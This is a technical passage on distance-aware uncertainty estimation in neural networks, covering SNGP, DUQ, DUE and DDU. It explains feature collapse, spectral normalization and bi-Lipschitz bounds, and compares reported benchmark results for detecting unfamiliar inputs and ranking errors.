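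If outcomes have mean zero and a variance of at most σ², the best worst-case prediction is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². A Gaussian process returns to this prediction far from its data. The prediction is safe only if σ² really is an upper limit, and a value fitted to slow motions may not be one.

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, let the variance grow without limit. They apply the definition of distance awareness to the network's features z and set

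σ²(x) = 1 / (2 p(z) g(z))

where p(z) is the estimated density of the training features at z and g(z) is a positive output of the network. Halving the density doubles the variance if g stays the same. They prove that the variance tends to infinity as the average distance from the training features does. They also state that it tends to zero as that distance tends to zero, but the average distance cannot reach zero unless all the training features coincide.

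An infinite variance never understates an error, but it gives an interval that contains every number, which is useless to an engineer. Bui and Liu therefore ask for sharpness as well as calibration, meaning that intervals should be as narrow as possible. How fast the variance grows depends on the density estimate and g, which both come from the training data. It does not depend on the errors the model makes far from that data.

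### Data with a hole in the middle

Average distance to the training data can rank inputs wrongly even with a sensible metric. Suppose operators recorded a robot's hand only while it traced a circle of radius r, so there is no data from the middle. The table compares three positions, assuming many exact measurements all around the circle. The Gaussian process has an RBF kernel with length scale r/2, and the table gives its variance as a percentage of the maximum.

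| Position of the hand | Average distance | Average squared distance | Distance to nearest recording | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the circle | r | r² | r | 91% |
| On the circle | 1.27r | 2r² | 0 | 0% |
| Outside, 2r from the centre | 2.13r | 5r² | r | 97% |

By either average, the unvisited centre is closer to the data than the recorded positions are. A model that met the definition would therefore have to be more certain at the centre than on its training data. The Gaussian process is sensibly less certain at the centre, so on these data it does not meet the definition it is supposed to illustrate.

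Squaring the distance extends the problem to every dataset, because the average squared distance from x to the training inputs equals the squared distance from x to their mean, plus a constant. The 2020 definition therefore measures only how far an input lies from the mean, whatever the shape of the data. Training inputs do lie on a circle in some practical cases, for instance when a dynamics model receives the sine and cosine of a joint angle and the joint has made a full turn.

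The same thing happens in one dimension. Suppose half the recordings have speeds spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 metres per second and the other half between 2.8 and 3. The average distance to the data is 1.4 at a speed of 1.5, where there are no recordings, and 1.425 at a speed of 0.1, in the middle of the slow ones. The density model of Bui and Liu would rightly assign a high variance at 1.5, provided its features keep the speeds apart, but it would then fail the definition. Bui and Liu prove that their model satisfies the definition, but their proof is one-dimensional and does not cover two clusters, because it assumes a single Gaussian density, whose peak coincides with the median, where the average distance is smallest.

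Far outside the data, uncertainty rises with distance under all the measures, so the choice between them matters mainly in gaps within the data. Distance to the nearest training input detects gaps, but a single faulty recording is enough to make the area around it look familiar. The variance of a Gaussian process depends on all nearby recordings, so it is slightly lower at the centre of the circle, which has data on every side, than at the outer point, although both are a distance r from the nearest recording.

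### An extreme value that may not matter

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the paper that introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), describe a different difficulty. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional random flips, and x₂ has no effect on it. The most accurate classifier ignores x₂. What should it do with the input (1, 1000)?

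The second value lies a thousand standard deviations from its mean, so the input is out of distribution. Whether a model should flag it depends on what x₂ stands for. If the inputs are medical measurements, van Amersfoort and colleagues would want to detect the abnormal value. If x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, they think the model is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether the model should flag the input.

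The data show only that x₂ has no effect within the recorded range. Workshop temperature might make no difference to a robot arm between 18 and 22 degrees but affect it at −20 degrees, when the grease in the joints thickens, so flagging the cold day would be correct. But if each recording also includes a timestamp, every new input is later than all the training data, and a model sensitive to the timestamp would eventually flag everything.

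In ordinary training, a network can discard any input that does not improve its accuracy on the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that forcing it to stay sensitive to all inputs can reduce accuracy, because it then has to represent changes that may be irrelevant. They recommend designing the network to ignore changes already known to be irrelevant. Convolutional layers do this for an object's position in an image, and an engineer can do it for the timestamp by leaving it out of the input.

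### Units and the choice of metric

The ranking of inputs by distance also depends on the units. For example, new state A has the same hand position as a recorded state but is 0.5 metres per second faster, while new state B has the same speed as the recorded state but is 20 millimetres away.

| Unit of position | Distance of A | Distance of B | Further from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.5 | 0.02 | A |
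| Millimetres | 0.5 | 20 | B |

A threshold of 1 accepts both states in metres but rejects B in millimetres, even though only the units have changed. A common remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation in the training data. This makes the units irrelevant, but it also makes the ranking depend on how much each input happened to vary. If the payload had a standard deviation of only one gram in the recordings, an extra 10 grams counts as ten standard deviations, as much as a large change in a speed that varied widely.

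No fixed rescaling works when the effect of a change depends on where it occurs. For the robot, a millimetre of height hardly matters in free air but matters greatly just above the table, where it separates free motion from contact. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding "not" to a sentence, which changes one word but can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. They argue that preserving the surface distance, such as the distance between pixel values, still gives a basic guarantee about the meaningful distance. They acknowledge that this guarantee is looser, and it weakens as the two distances diverge. They use bi-Lipschitz features to try to obtain it.

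### Density, detection and calibration

Distance awareness resembles three other properties, and a model can have any of them without the others. The density of an input describes how often such inputs occur, not how far away the nearest ones are. If one accurate recording out of 10,000 was made at 3 metres per second, the density there is low, but the distance to the nearest recording is zero. A change of units also affects density differently from distance. Switching from metres to millimetres multiplies the true density by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of inputs by density stays the same, although an estimate of the density can still depend on the metric.

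A density model alone is not enough to judge whether a prediction will be reliable, because a familiar input can still have an ambiguous label. Van Amersfoort and colleagues make this point about generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs. They also cite earlier evidence that likelihood under such a model is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images.

Out-of-distribution detection is a yes-or-no decision, so any score that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones works, whether or not it comes from a distance. The size of the score does not affect detection, because the threshold can be adjusted to match, but it does affect calibration. If a distance-aware model divides all its standard deviations by ten, the ranking stays the same and detection is as good as before, but the intervals become far too narrow. Liu and colleagues found that changing the overall scale of the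 Gaussian process in their own method generally had little effect on detection, while calibration was sensitive to it. They recommend fitting the scale on held-out data from the training distribution, but these data contain no information about the size of the errors far away.

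## How SNGP, DUQ and related methods measure distance

SNGP, DUQ and related methods estimate uncertainty with one pass through one network. A feature map h turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), called features, and an output layer, or head, measures how far these features are from those of the training data. The head receives just the features, so its distances are informative only if inputs that are far apart have features that are far apart.

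### Feature collapse

Suppose every recording of the robot arm used a payload of 0.5 kilograms, and a network learns to predict from speed and payload whether the part slips. After the engineers subtract the average from each input, the payload is zero in every recording. The weights that multiply it then have no effect on the training loss, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero, so the features depend on speed alone. An arm that carries 5 kilograms at a familiar speed then has the same features as one that carries 0.5 kilograms at that speed. Because of this feature collapse, no head can distinguish the two.

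Training a classifier also encourages collapse more directly. If the loss is lowest when all cat images have the same features, minimizing it requires the network to discard the differences between cats. An unfamiliar animal that differs from cats only in those respects then gets the same features as a cat. In two-dimensional tests by Liu and colleagues, a network with a GP head and unconstrained features still based much of its uncertainty on distance from the decision boundary, probably because its hidden layers could discard information not needed for the prediction.

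A bi-Lipschitz feature map cannot collapse. It satisfies

L₁‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x'‖

for all pairs of inputs, with fixed factors 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂. The lower factor keeps different inputs apart, and the upper one limits the effect of small, meaningless changes such as pixel noise. If an input lies at a distance d from every training input, its features lie at least L₁d from all the training features. Since an RBF kernel's correlation is only 0.01 at three length scales, a GP head with a length scale of 1 is certain to treat the input as unfamiliar once d exceeds 3/L₁. That distance is 6 for L₁ = 0.5, but 3,000 for L₁ = 0.001.

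### Spectral normalization in residual networks

SNGP obtains its lower factor from residual networks, which consist of blocks of the form

h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)

Each block passes its input along a skip connection and adds a correction g_l. Suppose the correction never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, with α < 1. For two inputs a distance d apart, the corrections differ by at most αd, so the outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. A feature map with L − 1 such blocks multiplies these factors:

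(1 − α)^(L−1) ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ (1 + α)^(L−1) ‖x − x'‖

Spectral normalization keeps α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At every training step, the method does the following for each weight matrix W:

1. Estimate the spectral norm λ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the most stretched direction.
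2. If λ exceeds a chosen limit c, replace W by cW/λ. Otherwise leave W unchanged.

For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, a limit of c = 0.9 rescales these factors to 0.9 and 0.15. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so after rescaling, a correction of the form max(0, Wx + b) has an α of at most c.

The skip connection is essential because spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch distances, but not how much it can shrink them. A weight matrix of zeros satisfies any such limit, and without a skip connection it would map all inputs to the same point.

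The bound weakens quickly with depth. For ten blocks, it gives these factors:

| α | Distances may shrink to | Distances may grow to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 58 times |
| 0.9 | one ten-billionth | 613 times |

With α = 0.9, a GP head with a length scale of 1 is guaranteed to flag an input only if it is at least 30 billion units from the data. This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the block x + max(0, −0.9x) turns every negative x into 0.1x, and ten such blocks bring the inputs −1 and −2 to within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other. A trained network is unlikely to consist of such blocks, but the guarantee's assumptions allow it.

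Liu and colleagues tune c on validation data. If the tuned value is 1 or more, the bound gives no positive lower factor. For example, the correction g(x) = −x has α = 1, and it makes the block output zero for every input.

### Why features cannot keep all distances

The bound also requires at least as many features as input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), while the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used for these images has 512 features. Any continuous map from the whole 3,072-dimensional input space to 512 dimensions must give some different inputs the same features. Liu and colleagues accept this and aim to preserve distances only approximately.

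According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Smith and colleagues found in 2021 that spectrally regularised residual networks approximately preserve distances on the low-frequency part of an image, under mild assumptions. The low-frequency part contains broad areas of light and dark but no fine texture. Average pooling, for example, keeps the difference between a large bright area and a large dark one, but it removes a two-by-two checkerboard of black and white pixels, which has the same average as four grey pixels. The result therefore does not guarantee that a network preserves the distance between an unfamiliar image and the training images if they differ only in texture.

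A robot's dynamics model can more easily preserve the information in its inputs if they are numbers such as angles, speeds and torques. For example, its first layer can map 21 numbers to 128 without losing any information. Liu and colleagues similarly used a dense layer in their two-dimensional tests to expand the two inputs to 128 dimensions before the residual blocks.

Even where the dimensions match, a tight limit restricts what the network can learn. According to Liu and colleagues, it can push each block towards the identity and make predictions worse. In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) cite the extreme case that a residual network with α < 1 cannot represent the function −x. In one dimension, this is because every such block is an increasing function, and so is any chain of them.

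Layer-by-layer limits also tend to be loose, because the most stretched directions of successive layers rarely coincide. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained spectrally normalized networks on y = 50x. The networks fitted the line only once the limit on the overall slope was about 100, though a limit of 50 should have been enough.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

DUQ uses a penalty in the training loss instead of a limit on the weights. For each class c, its head computes a value K_c(x) between 0 and 1 that measures how close the features lie to that class. The penalty at a training input x is

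λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

where the gradient measures how fast the sum of these values changes as the input moves. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and rises when the gradient is either longer or shorter, hence "two-sided". A one-sided penalty would apply only to gradients longer than 1. A constant function would then incur no penalty, although it collapses all inputs.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUQ with a two-sided penalty, a one-sided penalty and no penalty on the two interlocking half-moons. DUQ was certain only near the data when it used the two-sided penalty. In the other two versions, areas of high certainty extended well beyond the data.

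Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative. At each input, the penalty controls sensitivity only in the direction of the gradient. If the sum of the K values changes at rate 1 with x₁ and not at all with x₂, the gradient is (1, 0) and the penalty is zero, yet the features may not depend on x₂ at all. They concede that feature collapse still seems mathematically possible and that a definitive explanation needs more work.

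The penalty can also conflict with accuracy. The classification loss pulls each training input towards the point where its class's K value peaks, but the gradient there is zero, which the penalty discourages. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.2% without the penalty and 93.2% with λ = 0.5. The penalty also raised the training time per pass through the data from 27 to 103 seconds, about as long as five ordinary networks take. The penalty isn't computed at test time, when DUQ is about 25% slower than one ordinary network and four times as fast as an ensemble of five.

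Two alternatives worked on the half-moons dataset but not on larger problems. One was an invertible network, which by construction cannot map different inputs to the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it on images, and concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important part of why image networks work. The other alternative was to penalise the gradients of the features themselves, which required a random estimate that was too noisy.

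### Networks with the limits built in

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi designed a network whose overall bi-Lipschitz factors follow from two chosen numbers, α and β, whatever weights it learns. For an input x, it works as follows:

1. Start with a network G(y) that is convex in y, meaning that its graph curves upward or is straight everywhere.
2. Add a parabola to obtain F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β).
3. Find the y* that maximises x · y − F(y).
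4. Output y* + αx.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension with a smooth F, where F'(y*) = x at the maximum. The added parabola makes the slope of F' at least 1/β, so when x rises by 1, y* never falls and rises by at most β. Adding αx gives the output a slope between α and α + β. The corresponding result in any number of dimensions gives L₁ = α and L₂ = α + β.

In one test, several kinds of network were trained to fit a function that jumps by 1 at zero, so the best fit uses the steepest slope allowed. With the slope limited to 50, the new network reached 99.9% of the limit, spectral normalization 32.5%, and six other designs between 6.8% and 26.0%. This test concerns the upper factor, not the lower one, which prevents collapse.

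The design needs much more computation than an ordinary network because each prediction requires an optimisation to find y*. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put the difference at roughly tenfold, even with an efficient way to compute gradients. The basic version can also represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes some distance-preserving maps, such as a quarter-turn rotation in two dimensions.

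They then combined the design with DUQ's head, trained it on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and tested whether it could tell these images from handwritten digits. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, was 89.6%, compared with 86.2% for DUQ with its gradient penalty. This is weak evidence that a guaranteed lower factor helps, because the tested network had α = 0, so the construction set no minimum sensitivity in advance. The DUQ baseline also scored well below the 95.5% that van Amersfoort and colleagues had reported for the same pair of datasets.

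### SNGP's Gaussian process head

SNGP feeds its features to an approximate Gaussian process. For CIFAR-10, an exact one would have to invert a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix, so SNGP instead computes D random cosines of the features:

φ_i(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(w_i · h(x) + b_i)

The entries of each w_i come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each b_i is a random angle between 0 and 2π. Both remain fixed during training. Take two inputs with features h and h'. Averaged over the random angle b, the product 2 cos(w · h + b) cos(w · h' + b) equals cos(w · (h − h')). Averaged over w as well, it equals exp(−‖h − h'‖²/2). With enough cosines, therefore,

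φ(x) · φ(x') ≈ σ² exp(−‖h(x) − h(x')‖²/2)

which is the RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. The Gaussian process has become a linear model with D output weights for each class, and the Laplace approximation for last layers applies to it directly.

With two classes, the complete method has these steps:

1. Draw the random w_i and b_i and fix them.
2. Train the hidden layers and the output weights β together by ordinary gradient descent, with spectral normalization of the hidden weights at every step.
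3. In the last pass through the training data, add up the precision matrix, P = I + Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ, where each training example contributes one term and p is its predicted probability.
4. Invert P once to obtain the covariance Σ of the output weights.
5. For a new input, compute the mean logit m = φ · β and the variance v = φᵀΣφ.
6. Divide the logit by √(1 + (π/8)v) and convert the result to a probability.

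Liu and colleagues used D = 1,024, so the only matrix to invert has 1,024 rows, and training takes about as long as for an ordinary network. The hidden layers should stay fixed while the terms of the precision matrix are summed, since each term depends on them. Liu and colleagues found that letting the layers change during the last pass through the data made no significant difference, probably because the features had already settled. For regression with noise variance s², the factor 1/s² replaces p(1 − p).

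### SNGP far from the data

If the features move away from the data as the input does, an exact Gaussian process with an RBF kernel returns to its prior mean, usually zero, and its prior variance σ². A classifier with K classes then gives each class probability 1/K. The value of σ² hardly matters here, because a logit of zero stays zero whatever it is divided by.

For a dynamics model, σ² matters much more, since the variance is the only sign that a prediction may be wrong. Suppose the arm's recordings contain joint speeds of up to 0.2 radians per second, and the model predicts the change in joint angle over steps of 0.01 seconds. The recorded changes are at most 0.002 radians, and the fitted σ might be about that size. At an unfamiliar speed of 3 radians per second, the joint turns 3 radians in a hundred steps, but the model's mean prediction is no change. Even if the model's errors all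 add up in the same direction, the predicted standard deviation after a hundred steps is only 0.2 radians, so the true angle is 15 standard deviations away. After a thousand steps at the same speed, the ratio is still 15, but the error has grown to 30 radians.

With a finite number of cosines, SNGP only approximates this return to the prior. As the features move away in a straight line, each cosine keeps oscillating, so the mean logit does not settle at zero. If it was 5 at a single tight cluster of training data, its typical size far away is 5/√D, where D is the number of cosines, or about 0.16 with 1,024 cosines. Liu and colleagues observed such periodic fluctuations in a one-dimensional regression test. In theory, a sum of finitely many cosines also comes back arbitrarily close to any value it has taken, so the model could be as certain at some enormous distance as it is near the data.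 With a thousand cosines, an input is unlikely to be that far away in practice.

The effect on the variance can be more serious. Averaged along such a line, the products of different cosines cancel, and the variance comes to

σ² × (average variance of the D output weights)

where each weight has a variance of 1 before training. If the training data fix half of the weight combinations almost exactly and leave the others at their prior, the variance far away averages only σ²/2. A large set of precise robot recordings that covers much of the feature space could fix most of them, and the model would then be too certain everywhere. Using more cosines reduces the problem but makes each prediction slower, since the cost of the variance grows with D².

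### DUQ's distances to class centroids

DUQ replaces the usual logits with distances. Each class c has a centroid e_c, which is a typical feature vector for that class, and a weight matrix W_c, which lets each class ignore different features. For a centroid with n entries, the head computes

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as the certainty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 because it gave the highest validation accuracy. With this setting, K_c is 0.61 if the root-mean-square difference between the entries and the centroid's is 0.1, and 0.01 if it is 0.3.

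The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_c = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it is

−Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

so training pulls the features towards the correct centroid and pushes them away from the others. Gradient descent adjusts the network and the matrices W_c. The centroids follow a running average instead, because earlier networks of this type had been difficult to train partly due to unstable centroids:

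1. For each class in the current batch, count the examples and add up their vectors W_c h(x).
2. Multiply the stored count and the stored sum by γ, which is usually between 0.99 and 0.999, and add (1 − γ) times the new ones.
3. Divide the stored sum by the stored count to obtain the new centroid.

With γ = 0.999, each batch moves a centroid about a thousandth of the way towards the batch's average. The method also needs a penalty on large weights, since otherwise the centroids keep moving apart.

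The K values do not have to add up to 1, so DUQ can give every class a value near zero, which a softmax cannot do. Far along a ray, the features of a ReLU network change linearly, so K_c tends to zero for every class except those whose W_c maps the direction of change to zero. This holds even without the gradient penalty, but it does not determine how far from the data the certainty starts to fall.

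A medium K value is ambiguous. When an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the loss is lowest when both K values are 0.5, but an unfamiliar input at a moderate distance from one centroid can also get 0.5. Van Amersfoort and colleagues state that DUQ has no formal way to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. DUQ also depends on classes, so it cannot be applied directly to a dynamics model, which predicts quantities.

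### DUE and DDU

Two later methods keep the distance-preserving features and change the head. DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation, 2021) uses a Gaussian process with inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that stand in for the full training set and are placed in feature space during training. The model learns a distribution over the function's values at these points and uses the kernel to predict elsewhere. With m inducing points, it only needs to invert an m × m matrix.

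The prediction depends on the input only through its kernel values with the inducing points. With an RBF kernel, the mean and variance return to the prior once the features lie many length scales from all of these points, without the oscillations of random cosines. At smaller distances, the result depends on where training has placed the points. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the mean of a Gaussian process of this type did not return to zero between two clusters of data or at the ends of the plotted range. They add that newer versions may correct this.

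DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the softmax and measures familiarity separately. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the training features, with one component per class. As Gillis and Trappenberg describe it, low feature density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax indicates aleatoric uncertainty. DDU therefore avoids the ambiguity of DUQ's single number, which can reflect either kind of uncertainty.

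The density of a Gaussian keeps falling with distance, so DDU's score does not level off. Along a direction in which the features have a standard deviation of 1, the log density drops by 50 at a distance of 10 from the mean and by 5,000 at a distance of 100. The density does not measure how many newtons or radians a prediction may be off by, so an engineer who needs error bars has to convert it, as Bui and Liu do in their regression method. The class probabilities are still those of an ordinary network and can be close to 100% far from the data.

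The table compares the heads for an input whose features move away from all training features without limit.

| Head | Prediction far away | Uncertainty score far away |
|---|---|---|
| Linear last layer with Laplace | Keeps growing | Variance grows with the square of the distance |
| Exact GP with RBF kernel | Prior mean | Variance levels off at σ² |
| SNGP | Oscillates around zero | Variance oscillates around a value of at most σ² |
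| DUQ | Rejects all classes | Certainty falls to zero |
| DUE with RBF kernel | Prior mean | Variance levels off at σ² |
| DDU | Ordinary softmax, often near 100% | Log density falls with the square of the distance |

None of these scores depends on how fast the real system departs from the prediction. If the features collapse, so that unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones, all the scores stay at the values they take on familiar inputs.

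### Detection results from the original papers

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on two pairs of datasets that were known to be difficult. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
| DUQ | 95.5% | 92.7% |
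| Likelihood ratio of generative models | 99.4% | 93.0% |

On FashionMNIST, almost all of DUQ's advantage over the ordinary network comes from the head, and the penalty adds less than one point. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty does worse than an ordinary network, and the penalty adds 6.6 points. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the varied images within each CIFAR-10 class lead the network to collapse them onto the centroid. The ensemble also did relatively better on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble of ten networks reached 94.1%.

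For FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ using a third dataset of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, they chose the λ at which the model's uncertainty best separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images, which requires no unfamiliar data. The second approach is more realistic for a robot, whose operators cannot collect examples of every situation it might meet.

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP with each of its two parts removed in turn, which shows what each part contributes. They used large residual networks for the images and the language model BERT for CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot with 150 services. The unfamiliar inputs in CLINC are requests that none of the services covers. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over ten training runs.

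| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary | Spectral normalization only | GP head only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.6% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.9% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| CLINC | Uncovered requests | 89.7% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

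On the image datasets, nearly all of the improvement comes from the GP head. Adding spectral normalization changes the result by −0.4 to +1.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs. On the chatbot requests, the two parts together do clearly better than either alone. The image results therefore give little support to the claim that SNGP works because it preserves distances, but the text results and the two-dimensional tests do support it.

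SNGP was better than the ensemble of ten networks at detecting unfamiliar images from SVHN, whose house numbers look very different from the training photographs. The ensemble was better when the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR dataset and resembled the training images. Both comparisons used the largest class probability as the score. With a score based on the overall size of the logits, SNGP's result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 98.4%.

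The GP head also improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error fell from 10.7 percentage points for the ordinary network to 3.4 with the GP head and 3.0 with SNGP. Good detection does not guarantee good calibration. IsoMax+, a competing method, had the best single-network result for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 91.8%, but its calibration error was 52.5 points because its confidence was much too low.

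Liu and colleagues also combined DUQ's gradient penalty with their own GP head. This version did worse than an ordinary network on SVHN, with 93.9% after training on CIFAR-10 and 77.7% after training on CIFAR-100. They report that the penalty can make deep residual networks unstable to train and restrict them too much on harder tasks. Because they replaced DUQ's centroids with the GP head, this result tests the penalty rather than DUQ as a whole.

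### Later improvements

The most reliable way to improve on a single SNGP is to train an ensemble of them. An SNGP ensemble scored 96.7% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 92.0% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 97.3% on the chatbot requests, better than a single SNGP or an ordinary ensemble on all three. Ensembling addresses a different problem from SNGP, because separately trained networks learn different features, while a single SNGP doesn't account for uncertainty in its features. However, an ensemble has to run several networks at test time, so it loses the main advantage of a single-pass method.

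Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, extended SNGP to datasets with unreliable labels, such as ImageNet, which contains about a hundred breeds of dog that people often confuse. Their method, HetSNGP, adds random noise to the logits of the Gaussian process. A small network predicts the size of the noise for each class and how the noise correlates between classes. They report that HetSNGP did better than SNGP on several sets of corrupted or unusually difficult images.

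HetSNGP's prior mean of zero makes its class probabilities uniform far from the data only if the predicted noise is symmetric across the classes, a condition Fortuin and colleagues omit. Suppose three classes all have a mean logit of zero, but the noise for the first is much larger than for the others. The first class then has the highest logit whenever its noise is positive, which is half the time, so the probabilities are about 50%, 25% and 25%. The training data don't constrain the predicted noise far away, just as they don't constrain an ordinary network's variance outputs there.

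Gillis and Trappenberg place DUQ, DUE and DDU in the top tier of a three-level scale for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and describe SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods. These judgements draw on studies that used different networks and datasets, so they do not show which method is best.

Methods that use several networks still perform better in newer benchmarks. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet under the same conditions. On images very different from the training data, deep ensembles and CreRL, a method that represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, clearly outperformed a single ordinary network. The comparison does not rank either method against SNGP or DDU. The ordinary network was highly competitive when a classifier only had to decide which familiar images to decline to classify.

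## Whether distance scores predict error on images and in regression

A score that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones may not identify the wrong predictions. Suppose we test the robot arm on 200 motions, half at recorded speeds and half faster, and the model makes large errors only when the hand touches the table. This happens in 20 motions of each half and is unrelated to speed. Speed then separates the two halves perfectly but doesn't help predict the errors. The hand's height above the table identifies every error, though it doesn't distinguish familiar motions from unfamiliar ones.

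Speed passes the novelty test without access to the model, so it would do equally well with a much worse model. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore tested whether scores computed in a single pass through one network also rank predictions by correctness.

### Two measures of ranking

The first measure is the AUROC for errors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%.

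The second, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), works as follows:

1. Sort the predictions from most to least certain.
2. For every fraction q, compute the accuracy on the most certain fraction q and divide it by the accuracy on all predictions.
3. Average these ratios and subtract 1.
4. Divide by the value that a perfect ordering would give.

A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one about 0, and a worse than random one below 0. Suppose four predictions, sorted from most to least certain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The cumulative accuracies are 100%, 50%, 67% and 50%, and the ratios are 2, 1, 1.33 and 1, so step 3 gives 0.33. A perfect ordering would give 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.57. The AUROC is 75%.

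Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but both measures depend only on the order of the scores.

### Corrupted photographs

The comparison covers three methods designed to preserve distances (DUQ, SNGP and DDU) and three designed to keep information about the input in the features (MIR, DCU and PostNet). MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input, DCU first trains it to distinguish individual images, and PostNet learns the density of each class's features during training. The baselines are the entropy of an ordinary softmax, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

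All networks were trained on clean CIFAR images. Each test image had one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or motion blur, at one of five levels of severity. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 rAULC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 0.708 | 76.2% | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6% | 0.829 | 81.8% | 0.726 |
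| Deep ensemble | 85.0% | 0.833 | 82.4% | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 0.766 | 78.8% | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 77.3% | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 67.3% | 0.441 | 63.5% | 0.339 |
| MIR | 79.0% | 0.697 | 72.6% | 0.514 |
| DCU | 79.4% | 0.706 | 75.0% | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 78.4% | 0.676 | 74.3% | 0.603 |

SNGP is the only single-pass method that beats softmax entropy in all four columns, but dropout and the ensemble beat it in all four. DDU's AUROC is more than ten points below that of softmax entropy on both datasets. Each ranking mixes clean images with corrupted ones of every severity, so a score that tracked only the amount of corruption would still score above chance.

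The same networks were competitive at detecting unfamiliar images. Postels and colleagues attribute the difference to the features, which contain information about whether a prediction is correct but also much that is irrelevant to it. A density over features depends on both.

### Simulated driving scenes

The second set of experiments used semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. In one test, Postels and colleagues applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. For the other, they recorded scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, with the sun overhead in the training scenes. In the test scenes, either the sun sank in steps from 90 degrees above the horizon to 5 degrees below it, or rain increased in four steps.

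| Method | Cityscapes AUROC | Cityscapes rAULC | CARLA AUROC | CARLA rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 81.5% | 0.737 | 85.4% | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.6% | 0.785 | 84.3% | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 83.5% | 0.751 | 86.3% | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 0.759 | 85.3% | 0.813 |
| DDU | 73.1% | 0.542 | 46.7% | −0.038 |
| MIR | 72.9% | 0.564 | 74.4% | 0.619 |

On the CARLA driving scenes, DDU ranked errors slightly worse than chance. SNGP scored marginally below softmax entropy on both measures by the paper's own figures, although the paper says that SNGP consistently outperforms it here too. No method clearly beat softmax entropy. The ensemble had a higher AUROC than softmax entropy but a lower rAULC.

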